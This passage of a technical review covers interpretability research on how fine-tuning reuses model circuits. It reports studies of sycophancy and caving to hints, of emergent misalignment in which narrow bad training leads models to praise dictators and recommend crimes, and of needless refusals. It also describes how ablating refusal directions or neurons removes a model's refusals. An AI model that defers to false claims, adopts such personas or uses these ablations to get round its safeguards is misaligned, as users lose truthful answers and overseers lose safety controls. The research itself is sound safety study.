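A circuit can keep working in the same way when fine-tuning strengthens it. The position heads in Goat respond to the same thing as those in LLaMA, write information in a compatible form, and pass it to heads that use it in the same way. But high faithfulness only shows that the old heads can still recover most of the model's performance by themselves. A hundred other heads now contribute, so the model might perform well without the old ones, even though fine-tuning kept them.

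When a wrapper covers an ability, $c_\theta$ keeps its function but the model's answers change. The model that counts *a* and adds one still counts *a*, and deleting the right neurons can restore the old answers. The ability appears lost to a user, but an attacker or a developer who can edit the weights may find it nearly intact.

For a rewired circuit, the usual evidence shows only that the same components appear before and after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues did not test what each component does at each checkpoint. If a head now gets its input from different places, $h$ has changed, and the head may do something new even if its own weights haven't changed. Showing that the function was kept would require repeating the kind of patching that Prakash and colleagues did for entity tracking, this time on the new connections.

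Repurposing preserves the representation but changes $D_\theta$. The backtracking direction is still in the residual stream, and a probe trained on the base model's activations might well find it. But the probe would not show that the direction can now make the model backtrack.

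## Unwanted behaviour built from existing circuits

Fine-tuning can weaken behaviour that developers want, as when a reasoning model refuses less often than the model it came from. It can also bring out behaviour that nobody trained for. Researchers have traced three kinds of unwanted behaviour to parts of the model that seem to predate the training that exposed them: giving up a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one, agreeing with a user's false claim, and misbehaving broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Only the third involves training data with harmful content.

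### Answers that change with a hint

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an added cue, a piece of text that points to one option without giving real evidence for it. A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue and switches to the cued wrong option with it. Assistant models caved on 4 to 98 per cent of the questions they could answer, depending on the model and on which of four cues the prompt contained:

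- **Suggested answer.** The user writes something like "I think the answer is B."
- **Prior commitment.** The prompt includes a fake earlier answer and attributes it to the model.
- **Distractor fact.** The prompt adds an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.
- **Wrong few-shot example.** The same question appears earlier in the prompt with a wrong answer marked as correct.

These look like four different faults, and researchers have usually studied them separately. Gupta and colleagues tested whether they share a mechanism. They took questions where a cue had made the model abandon the right answer, replaced one attention head's last-token output with its output on the same question without the cue, and checked whether the right answer returned. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching the eight most effective heads together reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the changed answers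 across all four cues, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8 per cent.

The result was weaker in Qwen-2.5-14B, where eight heads reversed 44 per cent. In a fifth model, Gemma-2-2b, seven heads reversed 80 per cent of the answers changed by suggested-answer cues.

A set of eight heads could still be a mixture, with two for each cue. To rule this out, the researchers chose heads using three of the cues and tested them on the fourth. In the two models they tried, these heads reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the changed answers, compared with 1 to 6 per cent for random heads. This is strong evidence that the cues act through shared parts, at least in multiple-choice questions.

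Gupta and colleagues sort the heads into readers and writers. A reader attends most often from the last token to the letter of the cued option. A writer usually attends to something else, but patching it restores many correct answers. The names suggest that readers find the hint and writers act on it, but the evidence for this is weak. The cued letter also appears in the list of options, so a head may attend to it only because the model is about to choose it. The team tested the path from readers to writers in only one model, Gemma-2-2b. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, but only 1 when the writers kept their original outputs. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, but only 3 when the writers were fixed, so the writers evidently pass on other heads' effects as well.

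### Where the cue-following heads came from

In plain text, which both base and assistant models can read, assistant training significantly reduced caving in four of six pairs of models. It increased caving in OLMo-2, though not significantly when the researchers scored the answers the models actually wrote. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model caved on 75.1 per cent of plain-text questions and the assistant on 58.4 per cent. In chat format, assistant models seem to cave much more than base models, but very few questions can be compared because base models can barely answer in that format. On the questions that both versions of Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in chat format, the base model never caved and the assistant caved 47.5 per cent of the time.

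Gupta and colleagues also tested whether assistant training had changed the heads themselves. They used Tulu-3, an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B with public checkpoints from each stage of training. They copied the base model's query weights, which affect where a head attends, and its output weights, which determine what a head writes, into three readers and three writers of the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model followed cues 80 per cent of the time before the copy and 81 to 82 per cent after it. Copying the heads' key and value weights made no difference either. Copying weights can change behaviour in this setup, because the base model followed cues far more often when it was given the fine-tuned model's early layers.

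If the heads already existed, something else must make them active in chat. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model for 50 steps on 200 generic assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, its rate of following cues rose from about 20 per cent to between 86 and 94 per cent. The Tulu-3 checkpoint trained on 939,000 examples reached 80 per cent on the same questions. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which another assistant had given in to the cue. On unselected questions, the two models were about equally responsive to cues. Patching the original eight heads reversed 54 to 73 per cent of the new model's changed answers, so the behaviour mostly depends on the same heads.

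Even 200 examples of code had nearly the same effect, so the examples probably didn't teach the model to defer to users. More likely, the model learned to answer questions in chat format, and its existing tendency to follow hints carried over.

The behaviour can arise without any change to the weights. Eight turns of generic dialogue before the question raised the untrained base model's rate from 22 to 69 per cent. The chat roles affected the result. On 41 items that the model answered correctly whether or not the dialogue had roles, it caved on 46 per cent with the roles and on none when the same text appeared without them.

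The heads seem to be reused with their function unchanged. In the earlier notation, their operation $c_\theta$ accounts for little of the difference between base and assistant models, while their input $h$ depends on format and training. Gupta and colleagues did not patch individual heads in base models reading plain text, where those models cave without any help. Instead, they reset one whole attention layer at a time. The most effective layer accounted for about half the caving in both base and assistant models, and it was the same layer in three of five pairs. This is consistent with the same heads performing the same function, but does not establish it, because a layer contains many heads.

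### What the reinforcement-learning stage added

Gupta and colleagues measured susceptibility, the amount by which a cue raises the probability of the wrong option, in Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 before and after the last stage of training. This stage starts from a checkpoint trained with DPO and applies reinforcement learning (RL) on answers that a program can check. Susceptibility rose by 1 to 12 percentage points in 12 of 13 comparisons, 11 of them statistically significant, although this stage gives no obvious reason to follow cues.

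To locate the change, they ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and swapped attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position draws on every other position. The swap covered six layers just below the lowest reader head. Everything else in the receiving model used its own weights. When the RL checkpoint receives the DPO checkpoint's attention, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

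$$M = \frac{S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{swap}}}{S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{DPO}}},$$

where $S$ is susceptibility. Suppose a cue adds 20 points to the wrong option before RL and 26 after it. A swap that brings the RL checkpoint down to 22 has moved 4 of the 6 points, so $M$ is about 0.67. For suggested-answer cues, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both model families, whichever checkpoint received the other's attention.

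Because those layers come before the reader heads, RL seems to have changed the input to these cue-following heads more than the heads themselves. Forcing only the reader heads to attend more or less to the cue shifted none of the difference in Tulu-3, but 36 to 37 per cent of it in OLMo-2. A researcher who examined only the eight heads could miss this upstream strengthening.

The researchers had decided in advance that the chosen layers must move more than twice as much as any control set, but in Tulu-3 they did not. Two random sets that included layer 17, which contains the main writer, moved 63 to 74 per cent. A second round excluded that layer, and none of its 40 random sets moved as much as 30 per cent in either direction. This makes a general disturbance an unlikely explanation, but the team designed the second round after seeing the first round's results and used the same questions.

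Gupta and colleagues set rules in advance and list all 13 that failed. The one comparison at 70 billion parameters showed no increase in susceptibility. This is weak evidence against an effect at that scale, because the released RL update changed the weights 45 times less than the one at 8 billion. Training recipes also differ, and Meta's own assistant was about 15 points less susceptible than Tulu-3, which was built from the same base model.

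Outside multiple choice, the circuit explains much less. When models answered open questions after a user stated a wrong belief, patching the heads reversed 15.6 per cent of changed answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, patching the best random set of heads reversed 5.4 per cent. Patching the circuit's heads had a larger effect when a user challenged a correct answer and the model withdrew it, reversing 75 per cent of those retractions in Gemma and 44 per cent in Llama.

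This circuit makes the model follow correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. When a user claims to know nothing about the topic and to be "almost certainly wrong", Gemma-2-2b still chooses the option the user names 71 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent without the cue. When the researchers reduced the model's attention to a suggested answer to a tenth of its normal level, they removed 75 per cent of the added caving, but also 76 per cent of the accuracy that a correct suggestion adds. A repair would have to reduce the influence of wrong suggestions while preserving that of correct ones.

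### Heads that respond to false claims

A model that agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia may have failed to detect the error, or may have detected it and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the second explanation, based on twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The paper compares sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, with what it calls "lying". It uses that term broadly, since in the main "lying" task the model only has to judge whether a statement is true or false, and Pandey makes no claim about intent.

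A head has to meet these criteria to count as shared:

1. It ranks among the top $K$ heads on each task separately, using different questions for the two tasks.
2. It writes in similar directions on both tasks, more so than a permutation test would produce by chance.
3. Patching shows that it, or the shared set, affects the answer.
4. It matters for behaviour, which Pandey assesses separately because large models may have substitutes for it.

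The ranking uses how much a head's output differs between true and false claims:

$$w_h = \left\lVert W_O^h\left(\bar v_h^{\,\text{false}} - \bar v_h^{\,\text{true}}\right)\right\rVert,$$

where $\bar v_h$ is the head's average output before its output matrix $W_O^h$. $K$ is the square root of the number of heads, rounded up, so two random rankings would share about one head. The actual share ranged from 40 per cent of the top $K$ in Phi-4 to 87 per cent (13 of 15 heads) in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67 per cent.

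Li and Subramani's warning applies here, since heads that serve every task would also overlap. Pandey therefore compared sycophancy with unrelated sentiment and topic tasks. Their overlap was 4 to 7 times chance, while tasks that involve judging correctness overlapped at 12 to 25 times chance. So all these tasks share some general heads, and the correctness tasks also share more specific ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the effects of individual connections between heads also matched almost perfectly across the two tasks.

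The ranking is the weak point, because a head can write very differently for true and false claims without affecting the answer. When Pandey instead ranked heads by patching them one at a time, the tasks still shared 10 or 11 of the top 15 in two small models. In Llama-3.1-8B they shared only 3 of 15, compared with 21 of 32 under the original ranking. In five of six models, at least one of the twenty most important heads also wrote in somewhat opposite directions on the two tasks.

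Opinions show most clearly that the same head can serve different functions. When a model agrees with a claim that has no factual answer, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza, some of the same heads rank highly. But the direction for agreeing with an opinion is nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual error, so what these heads write depends on the task.

Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent and left factual accuracy almost unchanged, at 70 per cent against 69. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same heads detect falsehoods, because losing them should then make true-or-false judgements worse. The model may have another route for those judgements. The effect on sycophancy also differs between models, since silencing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B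 lowered it by 61 points.

### Sufficient without being necessary

Redundancy, like that of the backup heads in GPT-2 small, could explain some of the apparent contradictions. If other heads can also signal that a claim is false, the shared set of heads can be sufficient to restore the signal without being necessary for it.

Pandey finds this kind of pattern in models with 70 billion parameters. In Mistral-7B, patching in or ablating the shared heads had more effect than doing the same with random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, patching still worked, but ablation did not have the predicted effect. Only 57 of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B are in the shared set, so other heads could plausibly compensate when those are ablated.

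Calling the shared heads "sufficient" is generous for the 70-billion-parameter models, where patching them in restored about 13 per cent of the gap. A fully sufficient set would restore all of it, and in Phi-4, paths from the shared heads restored 90 to 102 per cent. The ablation result would also look the same if the heads mattered little. Pandey suggests that Llama-3.3-70B was sycophantic too rarely, at 3.5 per cent, for ablation to show much. But the rate could still have risen, and removing the sycophancy direction raised it by 27 points in the same model. Ablating the suspected substitutes together with the shared heads would test redundancy directly.

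These heads seem to predate assistant training to some extent, since the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B shows an overlap of 7 heads in 15. When developers turned Mistral-7B into the assistant Zephyr with DPO, sycophancy rose 3.6-fold, but the agreement between the two tasks' rankings of heads stayed the same. Meta's updated training of Llama-3.1-70B into Llama-3.3-70B cut sycophancy from 39 to 3.5 per cent, but the overlap only fell from 57 to 51 of the top 72 heads.

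Pandey also trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B to contradict users who were wrong, with a control that used the same prompts but scrambled preferences. Sycophancy fell from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral and from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma. A probe trained to detect false user claims transferred to false statements about as well after training as before. The models therefore still encoded whether a statement was false, though a probe can't show that they still use this information.

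Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. Pandey takes this to mean that training masked the circuit without removing it. But these figures imply agreement of about 30 per cent in the altered Llama-3.3, still below the 39 per cent in the unaltered Llama-3.1, so the update must have changed something else as well. The direction has the same kind of effect in both models, which counts against repurposing. The evidence shows that the heads persist and still distinguish true from false, but not that each one does the same job before and after the update.

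### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the model learned something from the code's apparent intent. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that it was 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

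Other teams soon produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. Researchers proposed two related explanations in 2025. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different narrow datasets acquire nearly the same direction in the residual stream, and that a direction from one model can be used to suppress misbehaviour in another. The other explanation is that pretraining leaves a model with features for harmful personas, such as villains and manipulators, and fine-tuning on bad examples amplifies them. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that training on maths problems with invalid solutions makes a model more likely to give evil responses, so the narrow data doesn't have to involve anything dangerous.

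A shared direction could come from different attention heads in each model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the heads responsible in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice. They computed a misalignment direction for each version, then patched its heads one by one into the original assistant to see which moved the residual stream furthest along that direction. Of 368 candidate heads, three ranked in the top five for all three versions. Even if only the 96 heads in the layers concerned were eligible, choosing five at random for each version would give an average of about 0.01 heads common to all three.

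They then gave each fine-tuned version's top five heads the outputs those heads have in the original assistant, and counted misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuned on | Unchanged | Five chosen heads reverted | Random heads reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute, although these rates come from only nine prompts. All three versions started from the same assistant and had almost the same training settings, so agreement between them is less surprising. As with the value fetchers in entity tracking, the heads may just pass on a change that training made in earlier layers. Haseeb and Tahir did not establish what the three heads do in the original assistant, so their experiment can't show whether the heads kept an existing function or gained a new one.

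### Was the persona there before?

Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations should reflect how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions of this difference in each. The subspaces overlapped by 51 per cent on average, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for random ones. Most of their common core lay outside the corresponding core for writing style.

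When Nadaf removed the subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning on bad examples, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random subspace left them at 27.5 per cent. Nadaf also added the subspace to the original assistant without fine-tuning, which made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. Adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

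In the injection experiment, the persona subspace produced misalignment even in the model from before the fine-tuning, whereas Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction did not make the base model backtrack. By the definitions used here, the persona subspace is therefore reused with its function kept. Narrow training seems to switch on, in the wrong contexts, a disposition the model could already express.

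The removal experiment is harder to interpret because it also stopped the model from giving the bad advice that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so the model may not have learned the narrow lesson in the first place. When the subspace was removed only after training, about a third of the misalignment disappeared. Either the trained model can produce the behaviour in other ways, or removing the subspace after training is a weaker intervention. All of these results come from a single-author preprint on one model. That model had already been trained as an assistant, so the subspace could have formed during that training instead of pretraining.

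Evidence on the origin of emergent misalignment is mixed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning amplified features related to deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and suppressed others related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. These results support the persona account in more than one model.

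They then searched a million documents from a pretraining corpus for text that activates the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and responses based on this content reliably caused misalignment, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not. The model may therefore learn the persona from such stories, but adopt it as an assistant only when trained on examples written as an assistant's replies. The cue-following heads similarly depended on chat roles.

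*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) links emergent misalignment to pretraining. A model's activations on the test questions, recorded before the harmful fine-tuning, predicted how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. This held for activations from both the pretrained model and the assistant. The evidence is correlational, and it can be explained without a persona. The fine-tuning may simply have the most effect on questions whose activations resemble those of the training prompts, which would also fit the overlap the team found between the two.

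Some 2026 results complicate the idea that the model infers a bad character from bad intent. In Nadaf's model, the first training step on insecure code pushed slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version, but a step on harmless chat pushed harder than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Soligo and colleagues argue that models become broadly misaligned because training reaches a broad solution more easily than a narrow one. This is compatible with an existing persona, which would be one reason the broad solution is easier to reach.

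Harmless training data can hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues (2026; also described in *Knowingly Wrong*) found that misalignment disappeared from general tests when they fine-tuned models further on benign data or mixed good data in with the bad. The models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training data.

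## What a refusal is made of

To decline a harmful request, a language model has to recognise the harm, often from a word or two in the middle of the prompt, and carry that information to the position where the reply begins. There it has to favour refusing over answering, and then word the refusal. If these steps depend on different parts of the network, later training could break one and leave the others intact, and a user would see the same result whichever step had failed.

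### From one direction to several

Early work treated refusal as a single signal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. According to the summary in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026), adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them refusing harmful ones. This held in 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

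Later studies found that the refusal direction combines things a model can represent separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported that harmfulness has its own direction. Steering along it makes a model judge a harmless request to be harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to make the model decline without changing its judgement of harmfulness. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) describes two related findings. Wu and colleagues split refusal into one axis for recognition and another for execution, and Wollschläger and colleagues described refusal as a cone that contains several independent directions, with the difference of means running along its axis.

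A simple example shows why the original experiments could succeed even if there are several directions. Suppose that two perpendicular directions of length 1, $u_1$ and $u_2$, can each trigger a refusal, and that harmful prompts activate both equally. The difference of means then gives

$$d = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad d \cdot u_1 = d \cdot u_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.71.$$

Adding $\alpha d$ to the residual stream raises both signals by $0.71\alpha$, and the model refuses, just as it would if $d$ were the only refusal direction. The 2024 result is still good evidence that one direction can control refusal, but it can't show how many signals the model uses.

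Models also decline questions when they don't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the directions for the two kinds of refusal in fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It subtracts a matched control from each direction to reduce the influence of prompt length and format. If the two kinds share a component, part of the "refusal direction" concerns declining in general rather than harm.

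### Recognising harm and passing the signal on

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for the parts behind each step in six assistant models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a model, and sorted components into three groups:

- **Harmful detection heads** pay more attention, from the end of the prompt, to the word that differs when that word is harmful.
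- **Refusal heads** write strongly along the refusal direction while the model is producing its reply.
- **Safety neurons** are MLP neurons that write strongly along the same direction.

Chu and colleagues tested whether the detection heads drive the refusal heads by swapping only the detection heads' output between the harmful and harmless prompts in each pair. They measured how much of the difference in the refusal heads' output this swap accounted for. In five of the six models, it was 20 to 35 per cent when the harmful prompt received the harmless signal, and 39 to 71 per cent when the harmless prompt received the harmful signal.

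Redundancy, like that of the backup heads in GPT-2 small, would explain why adding the signal has more effect than removing it. The exception was LLaMA-3-8B, where the two figures were 0.7 and 18.2 per cent. Evidently, either its detection heads matter much less or the search missed the important ones.

The labels depend partly on how the researchers searched. They considered only attention heads for detection, reasoning that a neuron works at one position and can't compare words. But a neuron at the position of "bomb" can respond to that word, and a head can then carry that response to later positions. They also derived the refusal direction from the difference between replies that refuse and replies that help. These replies differ in many ways besides refusing, so some refusal heads may have more to do with style.

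In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) studied 18 pairs of base and assistant models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes on the output of each attention block and each MLP block to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Averaged over layers, the probes did better on attention output than on MLP output in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in the early layers. Adding an early attention block's output to the residual stream also made the two kinds of prompt easier to separate, while adding an MLP block's output made little difference.

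MLP outputs still carried information about harm, so this information isn't confined to attention blocks. Weng and colleagues suggest that the MLP blocks may repeat information already in their input. Probes can't show which of this information the model uses, but the finding agrees with Chu and colleagues' evidence that attention heads supply an early signal.

### Choosing to refuse

To measure the next step, Weng and colleagues used two lists of tokens, $R$ for words that tend to open a refusal and $C$ for words that tend to open a helpful answer. For a state $h$ of the residual stream, the refusal score is

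$$S(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)},$$

where $z_t(h)$ is the score the model would give token $t$ if $h$ were its final state. A block's contribution is $S$ after the block minus $S$ before it. If an MLP block raises the score by 3 on harmful prompts and by 1 on harmless ones, its harm-selective contribution is 2.

By this measure, MLP blocks contributed more than attention blocks in all 18 assistant models, mostly near the end of the network. In an intervention experiment, changing early attention shifted the final refusal score, and resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much more of that shift than resetting the later attention outputs did. The harm signal therefore seems to reach the refusal score largely through the later MLP blocks.

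The measure may exaggerate how late this happens. It treats every intermediate state as if it were the last one, but early layers may encode a coming refusal in a form that only later layers turn into word scores. This problem affects the intervention experiment less, because that experiment uses the score at the end of the network.

Six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 reasoning models appear to carry the information that a request is harmful for hundreds of words before it affects their preference for refusing. Probes could detect harmfulness throughout the written reasoning, though less well in the middle. The MLP contribution to refusal stayed weak a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, then jumped to a median of 16.8, summed over layers, at the position just before the answer. With reasoning switched off, it was 13.9 at the same position.

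Failures can also begin at different steps. Weng and colleagues scored each prompt on recognition and on refusal writing. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) scored low on both. Others scored higher on recognition, but lower on refusal writing than harmful requests that the model correctly refused. Harmless requests that models wrongly refused had higher recognition scores than the ones they answered, so many needless refusals probably begin when the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

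Several studies report that disabling a small share of an assistant model's components weakens its refusals, but this alone doesn't show which step has failed. Strengthening components is somewhat more informative. When Chu and colleagues amplified the detection and refusal heads together, five of the six models resisted one adaptive attack better than when either group was amplified alone. In the sixth, Qwen3-4B, amplifying only the detection heads produced safe replies to 50 per cent of the attacks, and amplifying the refusal heads as well reduced this to 19 per cent. The steps therefore interact, and strengthening both can work less well than strengthening one.

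### Wording the refusal

A model can refuse with an apology, a statement of policy or an offer of help with something safer. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) found that the wording of a refusal can depend on different parts of the model from the decision to refuse. They identified about 50 MLP neurons linked to a refusal's opening words. Disabling these neurons changed the format of 80 per cent of replies to 520 harmful requests, but only three replies complied, all with disclaimers.

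This result makes scores based on opening words harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues' score compares words such as "Sorry" with words such as "Sure", and its sign predicted whether the model would refuse on 94 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts in three model families. The first word therefore reliably indicates the decision in an unaltered model, but it may not after an intervention, because the model can lose its usual opening and still refuse. Weng and colleagues' refusal score has the same weakness, so some of the effect it measures in late MLP blocks may be on wording rather than the decision to refuse.

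The wording neurons also don't work the same way in every model family. Liu and colleagues found refusal concentrated in MLP blocks in Qwen models and more widely distributed in Llama models. In Gemma models, disabling the neurons they identified had no effect on the score. The researchers attribute this to an additional rescaling step after each block.

### Does alignment training create the mechanism?

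Two studies from 2026 asked whether base models, which sometimes refuse harmful requests, already contain a refusal mechanism. They came to apparently opposite conclusions.

Herring and colleagues studied eight pairs of base and assistant models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they selected the MLP neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. They found such neurons in both kinds of model, mainly in the last layers. In the assistant models, amplifying the neurons strengthened refusals and suppressing them weakened refusals. In the base models, either change mostly altered the content of the text. Herring and colleagues conclude that alignment training gives an existing structure a new function and that the refusal mechanism forms only during that training.

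In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a mask to find a small set of MLP neurons sufficient to produce refusals in the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The base models refused 48, 35 and 16 per cent of the harmful requests in one dataset. The selected neurons, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, produced a refusal every time when all the other MLP neurons were switched off. Yu and colleagues conclude that a weak refusal circuit already exists before alignment.

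| | Herring and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they chose neurons | Activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts | A trained mask needs them to produce refusals |
| Nearest step | Recognising harm | Producing a refusal |
| Test in base models | Does changing their activity change refusals? | Can they refuse alone, and do refusals stop without them? |
| Result | Mostly changes in content | Yes to both |

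The two studies use different definitions and tests, so both results can be correct. In a base model, some neurons may respond strongly to harmful text without affecting the reply, while others produce the occasional refusal. Neither study identifies a circuit in the full sense, because neither traces the connections between the neurons it found.

The two teams also disagree about how often base models refuse. For Qwen2.5-7B, which both tested, Herring and colleagues report 20 per cent and Yu and colleagues 35 per cent. The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, from successive releases, refused 4 and 48 per cent of requests. The teams used different prompts and scoring. If a model refuses only 4 per cent of requests, an experiment has almost no refusals to remove.

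Herring and colleagues report that suppressing the selected neurons caused no meaningful change in base models, but their figures fit this conclusion less well for the base models that refused more often. Suppression lowered the refusal rate in seven of the eight base models. In the two largest, the rate fell from 35.4 to 21.2 per cent and from 12.1 to 3.0 per cent. With about 100 prompts per model, these differences are uncertain, but they are too large to count as evidence of no effect.

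Their claim that training changes function but not structure also needs a closer comparison. They selected neurons separately in each model and showed that both sets lie mainly in the same layers, with layer-by-layer results for two small models. Repurposing requires that the same neurons changed their effect, which this evidence doesn't establish. They could test it by amplifying the neurons they selected in the assistant and the same neurons in its base model.

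The problem with Yu and colleagues' method is that choosing which neurons to keep is itself a kind of training. Their mask raised Mistral's refusal rate from 16 to 100 per cent without changing any weights, so the search produced a much stronger behaviour than the one it was meant to locate. A network that refuses everything would also score 100 per cent on harmful requests. Removing the selected neurons ended almost all refusals, while removing random sets of the same size had much less effect, but the search had also favoured neurons whose removal makes the model comply. A better control would train a mask for some arbitrary stock reply. If that also produced a compact "circuit" in a base model, we would learn little about pretraining from finding one for refusal.

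Repeated searches also gave different answers. Circuits from independent runs on the same model had a Jaccard overlap of 0.26. For two sets of equal size this means that about 41 per cent of the neurons in each also appear in the other:

$$\frac{2J}{1+J} = \frac{2 \times 0.26}{1.26} \approx 0.41.$$

Chance would give an overlap of about 0.004, so the searches find something in common, but there is no single refusal circuit. When Yu and colleagues followed a refusal circuit through alignment, successive versions overlapped by 78 to 98 per cent, but each search started from the previous result, which makes a high overlap more likely.

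### Training only the extracted circuit

Yu and colleagues then tested whether training the circuit is a good way to strengthen refusals. They applied safety training with low-rank updates to only the extracted neurons, and compared this with training an equal number of random neurons. The figures below are the percentage of harmful requests from one benchmark that succeeded. The two right-hand columns show averages over four training runs.

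| Starting model | Before safety training | Random neurons trained | Extracted neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 20.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0% | 19.8% | 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 12.6% | 5.4% |

Training the extracted neurons worked better than training random ones in all three models, but training random neurons still achieved roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the same reduction. Safety training can evidently build or strengthen refusals in many places, so the model doesn't need the extracted circuit to learn to refuse, though starting there helps. For Mistral, the researchers used an instruction-trained version because the base model didn't follow the prompt format reliably, so that comparison provides little evidence about what exists before alignment.

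Restricting the updates to selected neurons also reduced needless refusals in Llama, to 1.6 per cent from 18.8 per cent with ordinary LoRA training on the same refusal examples. But restricting them to random neurons gave 2.8 per cent, so most of the benefit seems to come from training fewer parameters, not from choosing the right ones.

Weng and colleagues help to narrow the dispute because they measured recognition and refusal writing separately in 18 pairs of base models and assistants. Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and assistant training did not systematically improve detection. But the MLP contribution to refusal increased in all 18 pairs. In the typical base model, the last quarter of the layers supplied 23 per cent of the positive contribution, about what an even spread would give. In the assistants it supplied 64 per cent. Base models' MLP blocks favoured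 refusal words over comparable sets of control words by a factor of only 1.1, compared with 4.2 in assistants.

The evidence so far therefore fits an intermediate account, in which a model learns during pretraining to recognize harm and, to some extent, to write refusals, and alignment training makes recognizing harm trigger a refusal far more reliably. It is still unclear whether alignment training does this by connecting existing parts or by building new ones in the late layers, because Weng and colleagues measured whole blocks. Their refusal score also depends on a list of words, so it may miss other ways that base models decline.

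Artificial tasks make the origin of a mechanism easier to trace. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) examined models that were trained on copying tasks and then trained to refuse one of them. Under a balanced training schedule, the tasks shared mechanisms. In these models at least, refusal training reused those existing mechanisms, which apparently made the models needlessly refuse the other task too. An imbalanced schedule gave the tasks more separate directions.

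### Small changes to the weights

Earlier studies had suggested that safety training leaves most of a model intact. In 2024, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?*, by Samyak Jain and colleagues, compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which trains a model to lose selected knowledge or behaviour. All three changed the MLP weights only slightly, and Nguyen and colleagues cite this as the reason such methods fail.

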